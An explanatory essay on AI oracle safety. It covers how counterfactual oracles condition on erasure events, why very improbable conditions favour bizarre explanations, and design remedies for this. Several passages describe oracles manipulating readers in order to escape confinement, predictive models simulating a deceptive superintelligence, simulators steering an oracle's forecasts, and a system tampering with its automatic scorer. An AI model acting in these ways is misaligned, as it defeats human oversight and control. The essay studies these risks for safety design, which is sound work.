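# How an AI oracle should answer questions conditioned on extremely improbable events

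## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that acts only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. AI safety researchers have long studied oracles as a way to use a very capable system while leaving it little room to do harm. In some of their designs, the oracle answers as if an improbable event has happened, most often that its own answer has vanished before anyone could read it. This kind of reasoning uses conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The ordinary theory of conditional probability can give strange results when the assumed event is extremely improbable, and it gives no result when the event has probability zero.

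### How a prediction changes what it predicts

People act on what they read, which is why these oracles answer as if nobody will read the answer. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the safety of oracles, consider a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast comes true. Requiring accuracy therefore doesn't determine which forecast the oracle gives, and whatever does determine it is steering the market.

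Long before AI, economists and sociologists debated whether a public prediction can be correct when people react to it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that correct public prediction of social events is impossible. In replies published in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that at least one correct prediction exists, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Announcing 10% makes 10% come true, announcing 90% makes 90% come true, and 80% also works, though precariously. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for that choice.

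People who ask an oracle which dangers lie ahead hope to use the answer to avert them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that they therefore want a self-negating prophecy, a prediction that turns out false because people act on it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would lose reward by giving them one.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a harsher version of the problem, in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence is confined so that it can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would, if read, lead people to let it out. Escape earns the highest available reward, so an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer to any question.

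### The counterfactual oracle

Switching an oracle off before anyone reads its output removes its reason to manipulate readers, but also its reason to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle addresses this by earning a reward only when its answer stays hidden. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer afterwards. With some small probability, a random erasure event instead hides the answer from people and sends it to an automatic scorer. Once the facts are known, the scorer assigns a reward based on how close the answer was. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the same design as a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads it and the reward depends on accuracy. In both cases, the answer cannot affect the reward by influencing its readers.

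In symbols, let F be the quantity in question, say a share price three months from now, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let E be the erasure event, and let I_E equal 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper, in the sense needed here, if an answerer gets the highest expected score by stating the expected value of F, its probability-weighted average. The familiar example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If F has mean m and variance v, the expected score is −v − (m − o)², and this is highest at o = m. Shading the answer up or down only costs points. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a whole family of such rules: for any strictly convex differentiable function g, the score g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is proper, and g(o) = o² yields the squared-error rule plus a term F².

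The argument for o = m assumes that m and v don't depend on o. They may depend on it once people read the answer, and an answer that moves F towards itself, or makes F less variable, can then score better than an honest one. The factor I_E fixes this. The expected reward is P(E) multiplied by the expected score given E. Given E, nobody sees o, so F has the same expected value whatever o is, and the best answer is the expected value of F given E. P(E) scales the expected reward of every answer equally, so its size doesn't affect which answer is best, as long as it is above zero. If P(E) is zero, every answer has an expected reward of zero and the oracle has no incentive to choose the best one.

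The guarantee holds only if nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer and the scorer has something to score. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, the answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. Users who lose an answer also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle could foresee this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. In that case, the users want the value of F given that both answers disappear, which is rarer than the loss of either one.

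The reward is unnecessary. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces the reward with a plain predictor that receives a history of observations, followed by a special message meaning "erasure", and gives its best forecast of the next observation. Armstrong finds this forecast easier to interpret than a self-confirming one because it describes what would have happened had nobody seen it, and so has "no loops in the definition". Running the predictor with and without the message also gives an estimate of how much publishing a forecast would change events. In this version, E is only an event that the query tells the oracle to suppose, and the forecast depends on what the oracle infers from it.

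### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a toy problem. They invented 26 companies and had a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, predict the profit of whichever company they named. When an erasure hid the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When investors and consumers saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For example, a company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased.

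They plotted the squared error separately for erased episodes and for episodes where people saw the prediction. It fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, because the network kept answering 6 for a company that would then make 7.8. Publication raises every correctly predicted profit by 30%, so if all the companies come up equally often, the mean squared error settles at about 19. For the company that made 7.8, a prediction of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

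Heitzig objects to this gap because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads the answer" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is sound for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn, and the second curve shows the size of the error. An investor who wants a figure that the oracle had no motive to distort is better off with the 6, and she can adjust for the effect of publicity separately if she knows roughly how the market reacts.

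More recent designs try to predict the world in which people do read the answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat a released prediction as something set from outside, and require a released value q to match the predictor's estimate of what happens if q is released. Several values may meet this requirement, or none, and separate code then chooses by criteria that people can audit. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a related training method that uses questions about how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, for many values of q. They call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. The system would almost never output some of those values, so this method also involves supposing improbable events.

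The experiment provides modest evidence. It confirms that the reward rule works as expected from the algebra when erasures follow a fixed pattern and the network can learn from examples of them. The network never had to work out why an erasure had happened or what else would probably be true if one had, as an oracle must when it uses its general knowledge to answer a question about a one-off event.

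### What a condition does to the rest of the picture

Such an oracle starts from a prior, the probabilities it gives to various views of the world before the evidence in hand. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering system built on these lines, has the prior favour simple theories: ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. Evidence then raises or lowers each theory according to how probable that theory had made the evidence. The result is the posterior. Supposing an event works in the same way as observing it, and the usual definition is the ratio formula:

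P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

In words, take all the ways in which E could come about, and ask what share of their probability also has A in it.

Suppose a farmers' cooperative asks a counterfactual oracle how large the harvest will be. A dry summer, with prior probability 0.7, would bring 100 tonnes, and a wet one, with probability 0.3, would bring 60. These are two background hypotheses about the rest of the world in which the erasure might happen. If the erasure has a chance of 1 in 1,000 in either summer, the ratio formula gives a dry summer a probability of 0.0007 / 0.001 = 0.7, the same as its prior, and the oracle answers 88 tonnes. If storms sometimes cut the power, raising the chance of an erasure in a wet summer to 3 in 1,000, the probability of a dry summer given E drops to 0.0007 / 0.0016, or about 0.44, and the answer drops to 77.5 tonnes. The cooperative asked only about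 the harvest, but the answer now also reflects an inference about why the erasure happened, even though nobody has manipulated anything and the scoring rule works perfectly.

A difference of about ten tonnes is a minor problem that a better random device could fix. The more serious cases involve much rarer conditions and come in two kinds that need separate treatment.

Suppose the erasure happens only if 100 tosses of a fair coin match a string of heads and tails written down beforehand. The probability is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰, so nobody should expect ever to see it happen. The ratio formula still works in principle, because it divides one very small positive number by another.

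We can replace the coins with a pointer that spins on a continuous dial, and let the erasure happen only if the pointer stops at one exact point. The probability that the pointer stops in a given arc is that arc's share of the rim. The point lies inside arcs as short as we like, so its probability is smaller than every positive number and must be zero. The same is true of every other point on the rim, yet the pointer has to stop at one of them. An event that is possible but has probability zero is called a null event. When we condition on a null event, the ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

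*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that if a query's condition has probability zero, any answer satisfies the training objective, and an oracle with a hidden goal could use that freedom to pursue it. The paper recommends rejecting queries whose conditions are impossible or fall below some small threshold of probability. The first recommendation treats probability zero as a sign of contradiction, but the dial example shows that an event with probability zero can still be possible. The second can conflict with the paper's proposal that users ask what would happen if the oracle's output were "immediately deleted", because the oracle would have to reject that question if deletion were rare enough to fall below the threshold.

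A designer has good reason to make erasures rare, because nobody can use an erased answer. If one answer in ten is erased, users must leave a tenth of their questions alone until the facts come in. The doctors in the earlier example would have to run their trial without the advice they had asked for, and if the question concerns an approaching epidemic, losing even one answer may be unacceptable. There is also some reason to make erasures more common, since, as Rubi and Johannes note, a system that learns only from hidden answers learns slowly and at great expense. An oracle that can reason about erasures without many examples to learn from mostly avoids this problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes the limiting case, a variant in which erasures occur only in the "planning world", the model in which the system works out its answer. An oracle that knew this for certain would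 assign probability zero to a real erasure.

So the designer wants E to be as improbable as possible, while the user wants an answer about the ordinary world, except that nobody reads the answer. The ratio formula does not guarantee both, because the rarer E is by ordinary means, the more conditioning on it favours any background that makes E likely, even one as far-fetched as a faulty device or a staged world. What should "given E" mean to an oracle if its answer is to stay tied to the ordinary background when E has a tiny or zero probability? What are the drawbacks and assumptions of each way of achieving this?

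## Why very improbable conditions favour bizarre explanations

Whether a rare condition spoils an oracle's answer depends on what else could have brought it about. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence changes probabilities, makes this easy to see when it compares two background hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)].

The first bracket is the prior odds of H₁ against H₂. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is on H₁ than on H₂. E may be very improbable on both hypotheses, but only the ratio of these probabilities matters. If the prior odds are a billion to one against H₁, but E is ten billion times more probable on H₁ than on H₂, then H₁ ends up ten times more probable than H₂.

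### A device that shows only zeros

Suppose an erasure happens when all k bits from a random bit generator are 0. A working device produces this result with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The device has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of being faulty, and a faulty device produces all zeros with probability 0.1, regardless of k. The user wants to know whether a factory will meet its production target. The probability is 0.7 if the device is working, but 0.1 if it is faulty, because the electrical trouble behind the fault would also disrupt the factory's machines.

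Given all zeros, the odds of a fault against a working device are

(10⁻⁹ × 0.1) / 2⁻ᵏ = 2ᵏ × 10⁻¹⁰,

if we round the prior probability of a working device up to 1. The oracle's answer is 0.7 times the posterior probability of a working device, plus 0.1 times the posterior probability of a fault.

| Bits (k) | Chance of all zeros from a working device | Odds of a fault, given all zeros | Probability of a fault, given all zeros | Oracle's answer |
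|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.11 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 33 | 1 in 8.6 billion | 0.86 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 110 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 1 | almost 1 | 0.10 |

The odds are even when 2ᵏ = 10¹⁰, which gives k = 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33.2. The answer changes abruptly around that point, staying within one percentage point of 0.7 up to 27 bits and within one point of 0.1 from 40 bits on. A user who saw sensible answers from a 25-bit device would have no warning that a 40-bit device would answer so differently.

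Beyond the crossover, extra bits hardly even make erasures rarer. The total probability of all zeros is roughly 2⁻ᵏ + 10⁻¹⁰, and the second term, which comes from faults, doesn't shrink as k grows. Going from 40 bits to 100 therefore barely changes how often answers are erased. Making the device a thousand times less prone to faults would raise the crossover by only ten bits, to about 43.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the same effect in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In a reported experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would have more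 than 100 nines after the decimal point before any other digit, almost regardless of the reader's prior belief.

Jaynes still doubts that Mrs Stewart was telepathic because other explanations fit the report equally well. The records may contain mistakes, she may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days or invented the results. He considers each of these more probable in advance than telepathy, so the evidence against luck supports them. He met the same effect when he and a colleague reported a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He writes that other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they suspected charlatans when they heard the true figure. The doubts faded only after he and his colleague gave out free programs that let anyone check the claim.

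An oracle also has many bizarre explanations available. Given E, they are together more likely than the ordinary background when the probability of E under that background falls below the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over all the bizarre background hypotheses H. That sum is the probability floor. If the faulty device were the only bizarre hypothesis, the floor would be 10⁻¹⁰. Adding a second device to check the first may remove most of that term, but the terms for the other hypotheses remain.

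### A rival that can fake anything

The most alarming explanation to include in the sum comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a language model as a predictor of the world. Given some text as an observation, the model infers what sort of world would contain that text, then predicts what else one would observe there. Hubinger and colleagues would like to use such a model to obtain research that nobody has done yet. For example, one could condition it on a full solution to the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) appearing within a year, then read the predicted solution.

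Human researchers are very unlikely to finish the job in a year. The model therefore has to weigh that possibility against another improbable one, that a malign superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human and hostile to human interests) already exists and has published a false "solution" to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a system could fake any observation that users might choose as a condition, and would probably know which one they would choose. If the superintelligence exists, the condition will almost certainly be met, so the condition's total probability is at least about as high as the model's prior for the superintelligence. If the condition is less likely than that to be met without a superintelligence, the model should mostly predict what the superintelligence would write.

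Taken literally, their comparison needs a small correction. Faking is one way the condition can come about, so if the superintelligence would certainly fake it, the condition's total probability can't be lower than the prior for the superintelligence. The comparison should be between this floor and the probability that the condition comes about by ordinary means. Hubinger and colleagues do allow for a superintelligence that would fake the condition only some of the time, which lowers the floor in proportion.

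A prior of one in a million would put this floor at about 20 bits, where the faulty device made no visible difference to the answer. The consequences are also worse, because a malign author would choose its words for their effect on the reader, whereas a fault only pulls the forecast towards a broken factory. Even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could do harm by roughly imitating a text written to manipulate people.

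Conditioning on a series of improbable events favours bizarre explanations more than conditioning on one, because the events' probabilities under an ordinary explanation multiply, while the prior probability of a bizarre explanation stays the same. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and if users feed it back to the model as the starting point for another such year, they multiply one small probability by another. A superintelligence that is already faking everything explains the longer sequence about as well as the shorter one.

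Users also can't easily tell how close they are to the floor, because that depends on the model's probabilities rather than their own. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war, which users might consider unlikely but not absurd. If the model understands international politics better than they do and considers such a war almost impossible, they may condition on it and fall below the floor without noticing. The floor can also rise over time. A predictor shown an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 should have inferred exceptional human players, while one shown the same game in 2022 should have inferred a computer. Uncertainty alone about what other AI laboratories are doing could make the prior for a hidden superintelligence quite high.

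Some conditions have less drastic explanations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model told of remarkably good alignment research might infer a world in which the field is further along. This hypothesis has a much higher prior than a hidden superintelligence and makes the condition reasonably probable, so it could receive most of the posterior probability. But no ordinary difference in the world makes 100 zeros from a working random device more probable, so the most ordinary explanation left is that the device is faulty.

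Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a condition very close to the erasure event, that nobody looks at the model's output. People would rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI has taken over. If a random number generator decides whether people look, they have a harmless reason not to, and the condition is weaker evidence of a deceptive AI. But the model could still assign some probability to a deceptive AI having broken into the generator or fooled people into believing that the numbers are random. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that even this condition raises the model's probability of a deceptive AI.

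Bayes' rule implies that a floor exists, but estimating its height requires guessing two quantities that nobody has measured: the model's prior for a malign superintelligence and the chance that such a system would fake the condition. The argument also depends on the model weighing hypotheses about the whole world roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and a model trained on text may do something cruder.

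### Prompts, fiction and staged worlds

An improbable condition can mislead a model even without a malign agent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model may treat a sufficiently unlikely text as a prompt that a person wrote to get a prediction from it. It might then predict how that person would have continued the prompt, rather than what would happen in the world the prompt describes. It may also treat the text as fiction or a joke. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious attempt to extract knowledge from a model, but it could also plausibly be an April Fools' post. Given a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, a model might reasonably infer that the video is animated.

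Fiction and prompts are common, so these explanations have far higher priors than a hidden superintelligence and can become the most likely ones even when the condition is much less improbable. They are also less harmful, since a user who receives an extended prompt or a parody has mostly just wasted a question. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to deal with the prompt problem anyway, because a model that only continues prompts is of little use.

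They also ran some informal trials on models from the GPT-3.5 family. When they prompted one to continue a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, which names a real alignment research group, the generated text said that the report presented a full solution. Another model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates.

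This only loosely fits the idea that a model explains an implausible premise by doubting the source. The model could judge the same article inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic again when dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm elections in years without any. Hubinger and colleagues say they only weakly believe that the model treated texts about the future as fiction. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the trials are poor evidence of how a current system would handle an improbable premise.

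### Simulators who want to steer the answer

However improbable a condition is, a simulation could reproduce it, so the probability that an oracle gives to being in a simulation adds to the total probability of bizarre explanations. Hubinger and colleagues remark that a lucky result from a true random number generator is a convenient thing to happen in a simulation, so it might make a model suspicious. Simulators may also want to influence the AI. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), describes how a distant superintelligence could affect what an AI considers its most probable surroundings by running many copies of it, so that the AI can't tell whether it is one of them.

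David Matolcsi illustrates this with a story about an honest oracle in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Humanity has to decide between going to war with an alien civilisation and giving in to its demands. People ask the oracle, for each choice, how likely their president is to approve ten years later of how they handled the crisis. War has the better prospects by any normal calculation, but the oracle considers that simulating a lone oracle at such a moment would take few resources, and that there could be millions of these simulations for each real case.

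The oracle then considers why anyone would run these simulations. One reason would be to influence real oracles, which can't rule out being simulated. The simulators would show a simulated oracle a disapproving president ten years later if it favoured war, and an approving one if it favoured concessions. The oracle guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore predicts approval for concessions, and the real humans give up territory because of what simulators would have shown a simulated copy of the oracle.

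The simulation argument doesn't require an improbable condition, because the number of simulations makes the bizarre explanation probable, as the likelihood ratio did in the device example. But an improbable condition makes the problem worse if the simulators can stage it at will. A fault that produces zeros isn't aimed at the factory, whereas simulators can choose both the zeros and what the oracle sees next.

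An older version of the argument, due to Paul Christiano, concerns the Solomonoff prior. This idealised prior considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The time a program takes to run does not affect its weight. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that one short way to produce our observations might be to run a different, simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve and simulate ours. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such beings, compared with something like a million bytes for the circumstances of an important decision made using this prior. The beings could predict accurately for a long time and then alter their simulation when a decision matters.

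One reply is that none of this is an attack. If the best available reasoning implies that an oracle is probably in a simulation, its users should believe the same about themselves and act on it. Cole Wyeth held this view, and explains why he partly gave it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior doesn't account for the fact that the predictor is a physical thing running on a computer. Under this prior, it is a surprising coincidence that the predictor is inside a robot on an inhabited planet, and simulators looking for decision makers would explain it. People know that whoever makes predictions about the world is part of it, so they have no reason to find this surprising.

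Matolcsi also thinks that the oracle and its users can reach different probabilities. In his story, a farmer who is about to lose his home objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But the oracle has only its own observations as evidence, and simulating only those would take less computation than simulating the farmer's life as well.

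Many simulators with different values might cancel one another out. Xu doubts this, because a universe's weight falls so steeply with its complexity that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. Matolcsi adds that all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves it. Commenters on his post reply that an oracle could not infer those values from the mere possibility that it is in a simulation, however much computing power it had.

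The strongest objections to the simulator argument concern how many conditions it requires. The simulators' world must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have the computing power to do it, and the oracle must be able to work out what they want. Wyeth lists these obstacles and guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He also notes that a predictor that goes through many important moments without interference should gradually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. In a comment on his own post, Matolcsi agrees that training wouldn't produce an oracle that reasons like the one in his story. The simulator argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that an ideal reasoner would give ordinary answers, but it is weak evidence about any oracle that people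 are likely to build.

Matolcsi suggests asking the oracle for expected values, which weight each possibility by how much the decision matters there. A choice about war affects a large part of the universe if the world is real, and very little if it is a simulation that uses little compute, so the real case dominates the expected value even if it is improbable. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he goes further and declines to give any probabilities for questions about simulations. For everyday questions such as whether it will rain, he assumes that the world is not a simulation and uses probabilities as usual. This makes the forecasts useful again, but he fixes the assumption by choice, and no evidence could overturn it.

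### The right inference for the wrong question

With the 100-bit device, the oracle's answer of 0.1 is a correct reading of the evidence. Somebody who really saw 100 zeros should call an engineer and expect the factory to miss its target. She would expect to win a bet against an oracle that still answered 0.7. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when the zeros come up. Nearly all such cases involve a fault, so 0.1 has the best expected score, and further training would make the oracle give it more reliably. But the user was asking about the factory in the ordinary world, not about what 100 zeros would reveal about the device. The zeros were just an arbitrary way of deciding when to hide the answer.

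Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, found the same mismatch in agents that evaluate each action by conditioning on taking it. In their example, the agent is almost certain to take an inferior action, and will take the best one only if it is hit by cosmic rays. Conditional on taking the best action, it has been damaged by cosmic rays and would pay a good deal to have itself reset. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the inferior one 8, and a reset costs 5. The agent then values the best action at 5 and chooses the inferior one, even though an undamaged agent could take the best action without needing a reset.

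Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the deeper problem with conditioning is not undefined probabilities but "spurious correlations", in which conditioning brings in facts about what could actually cause the action that are irrelevant to what would follow from it. Probabilities can be undefined if the world is deterministic and the agent can predict itself perfectly, because any action it won't take then has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives no result. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do avoids this, but the cosmic-ray agent already has that uncertainty and still goes wrong. A theory that only supplies a number where the ratio formula gives 0/0 could therefore supply one for the wrong world. Soares and Fallenstein then discuss causal intervention, which sets the action while cutting it off from its usual causes.

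To tell whether a way of supposing E has this problem, one can check what it does to the background. The unchanged-background test requires that

P(H given E) = P(H)

for every background hypothesis H. In the device example, the probability of a fault has to stay at 10⁻⁹, so the oracle should answer 0.7 minus 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the number of bits. Bayes' rule shows when ordinary conditional probability passes. Dividing P(H given E) by P(H) gives P(E given H) / P(E), so E has to be equally probable on every background hypothesis that has any prior probability at all. A faulty device would have to show all zeros exactly as rarely as a working one.

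The test applies only to the background, because the answer should still reflect whatever E causes. If nobody reads the forecast, for example, investors don't react to it. Some of these effects may be unwelcome. Hubinger and colleagues note that people in the predicted world who witness something almost impossible in reality, but easy to arrange in a simulation, have strong evidence that they are in a simulation and may behave very differently. Even if the device works, anyone who sees 100 zeros come up might stop thinking about the factory.

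Passing the test also doesn't settle the whole answer. For any event A that the user asks about, the answer is the sum over background hypotheses H of P(H given E) × P(A given H and E). The test fixes the first factor in each term at P(H), but the second must be specified separately. If E is a null event, the ratio formula leaves the second factor undefined even within the ordinary background.

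## Keeping ordinary conditional probability and choosing a better condition

A designer can keep ordinary conditional probability and look for a condition that the ordinary background explains best. In the case of the 100 zeros, the oracle correctly inferred a fault, and its answer was useless only because the designer had picked a condition that a fault explains better than luck does.

There is a good case for keeping ordinary conditional probability. An oracle already uses the ratio formula to learn from evidence, so it doesn't need a separate method for reasoning about suppositions. Its answers stay testable because the condition sometimes occurs, and someone can then check them. The designer can also choose the condition, since users want to know what happens if nobody reads the answer and don't care whether a coin, a dial or a clerk hides it.

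Let b be the probability floor, the total probability that E comes about in some bizarre way, and let ε be the probability that it comes about in the ordinary way. Given E, the bizarre explanations together have probability

β = b / (b + ε).

If E is equally likely under every ordinary background, the oracle's answer is (1 − β) times the ordinary answer plus β times the bizarre one. If ε is 1,000 times b, the answer moves about a thousandth of the way from the ordinary answer to the bizarre one. Strictly speaking, this still fails the unchanged-background test, but by less as ε grows.

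### Paying in unread answers

The more often answers are erased, the more of them go unread. For the faulty device, with its floor of 10⁻¹⁰, erasing one answer in ten million keeps β at 1 in 1,000, and the loss is negligible. If a hidden superintelligence has a prior probability of one in a million and would certainly fake the erasure, the floor rises to 10⁻⁶, and the same β requires erasing one answer in 1,000. But a single text by a malign author could do great harm, so the designer might want β at 1 in 100,000, which requires erasing one answer in ten.

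She can weigh the two costs against each other. If an unread answer costs V and an answer from a bizarre world costs L, the expected cost per question is roughly εV + (b/ε)L, which is lowest at

ε = √(bL/V).

If b is 10⁻⁶ and L is 100 times V, the best rate is 1 in 100. Because of the square root, the best rate is fairly insensitive to errors in her estimate of the floor. A floor 100 times higher than she thought would raise the best rate only tenfold.

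Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, interprets frequent erasures as an ordinary part of supervised learning, in which a system improves by comparing its answers with correct ones. On this reading, the oracle keeps learning for as long as it is in use, and an erasure means that a random draw has picked the current question for training. The draw comes after the oracle has answered, and the correct answer comes from a source that the oracle's output can't influence. Wei Dai quotes Paul Christiano's point that if the learner can't predict the draw, there "can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data".

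On this reading, an erasure is as ordinary as a factory inspector taking one item in a hundred off the line. The oracle also accumulates a record of past erasures. If all n erasures so far have been ordinary, we can be 95% confident that the share of erasures that are bizarre is below about 3/n. Showing that this share is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 erasures, all ordinary, or about 300,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1%. The record is weaker evidence against a manipulator who waits for an important question.

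Wei Dai lists dangers that remain even if erasures are common. An oracle may perform badly, possibly in a malign way, while it adjusts to a new kind of question. It may also predict that a hostile agent will control the source of the correct answers, and tailor its answers to that agent. Raising ε doesn't reduce this second risk, because such a takeover is just as likely whether or not an erasure happens. Wei Dai at first thought that a simple automatic scorer ruled out cheating, but reconsidered after Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with.

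### A chance process unconnected to anything else

A high erasure rate limits the influence of bizarre backgrounds, but it doesn't stop E from favouring one ordinary background over another. The farmers' cooperative got a distorted harvest forecast because storms caused both wet summers and erasures. Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) proposes tying the condition to a chance event that the AI cannot manipulate, such as a chaotic physical process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. If E has the same probability in a dry summer as in a wet one, the ratio formula leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the forecast returns to 88 tonnes.

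Armstrong would set the probabilities so that the ordinary outcome is almost certain and the other merely possible. Christiano objects in a comment that such an improbable condition can fall below the floor and lead to strange beliefs. A designer could try to remove those beliefs by giving the AI a very confident model of the world, but Christiano warns that "stuff can get weird fast". He has no such worry about conditioning on reasonably likely events, which he considers natural. Independence and a high erasure rate therefore work best together, because independence preserves the odds among ordinary backgrounds and a high erasure rate keeps bizarre ones rare.

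When a random number generator decides whether people read the prediction, Hubinger and colleagues would also have them promise in advance to obey the generator, and the predictor would have information about the promise. Conditioning on that promise would then add nothing strange to the predicted world.

But a random device can't remove the influence of other predictors. Other AI systems may forecast what the oracle would have answered, and people may read those forecasts even when they ignore the oracle's own answer. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition probably has to exclude powerful AI systems from the predicted world. That condition becomes less probable, and closer to the floor, as such systems become more common.

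### A secret target

A designer who needs a very rare erasure can at least avoid patterns that broken devices tend to produce. Suppose a second generator picks a secret target T, with every string of k bits equally likely, and an erasure happens if the device's output matches T. As long as T is independent of the output, the chance of a match is

Σₓ P(output = x) × P(T = x) = 2⁻ᵏ × Σₓ P(output = x) = 2⁻ᵏ.

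This calculation doesn't depend on how the device behaves. A device stuck on zeros matches the target just as rarely as a working one, so a match isn't evidence of a fault. In the factory example, the oracle's answer stays at almost exactly 0.7, even with 100 bits.

The secret target removes the largest term from the floor, but other faults can still produce a match. A power failure might set both generators to zero, or the part that compares the two strings might report a match regardless of its input. If such faults have a total probability of 10⁻¹², they set the new floor, and the crossover moves from 33 bits to about 40.

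It also doesn't protect against someone who knows the target and can set the device's output. Keeping the target secret helps only to the extent that it stays secret. If a hidden superintelligence has a prior probability of one in a million and a one in a thousand chance of learning the target, it contributes 10⁻⁹ to the floor. Anyone simulating the oracle's whole world could look the target up.

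Secrecy helps even less if the oracle conditions on a report of the match, because a forger can write "the strings matched" without knowing the target. Hubinger and colleagues stress that people can condition a language model only on observations, such as a text or a camera image, and not directly on the facts behind them.

### Settling for less remarkable conditions

Users can replace the erasure condition with a coin toss because they don't care what hides the answer. When they care about the condition itself, as when Hubinger and colleagues condition on a finished piece of alignment research, they can't substitute a coin toss, but they can choose a milder version of the condition.

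One remedy is to predict only the near future, which leaves less time for anyone to build a hostile AI. But a shorter horizon also makes the research less likely to succeed, so it helps only if it reduces the chance of a hostile AI by a larger factor than the chance of human success. Suppose that the chance of a hidden superintelligence is one in a million today and grows by 1 in 1,000 each year, and that it would certainly fake a solution. If human researchers have a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding within ten years, a solution that appears by then is ten times as likely to come from them as from the superintelligence. If their chance of succeeding within a month is 1 in 10 million, a solution that appears by then is more than 800 times as likely to come from the superintelligence as from them.

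Hubinger and colleagues also consider predicting the past. They would train a model only on data up to some earlier date and ask it about the years between then and now. The floor then depends on the probability the model assigns to a superintelligence having existed at that earlier date, which should be lower. However, the model can't learn from recent data.

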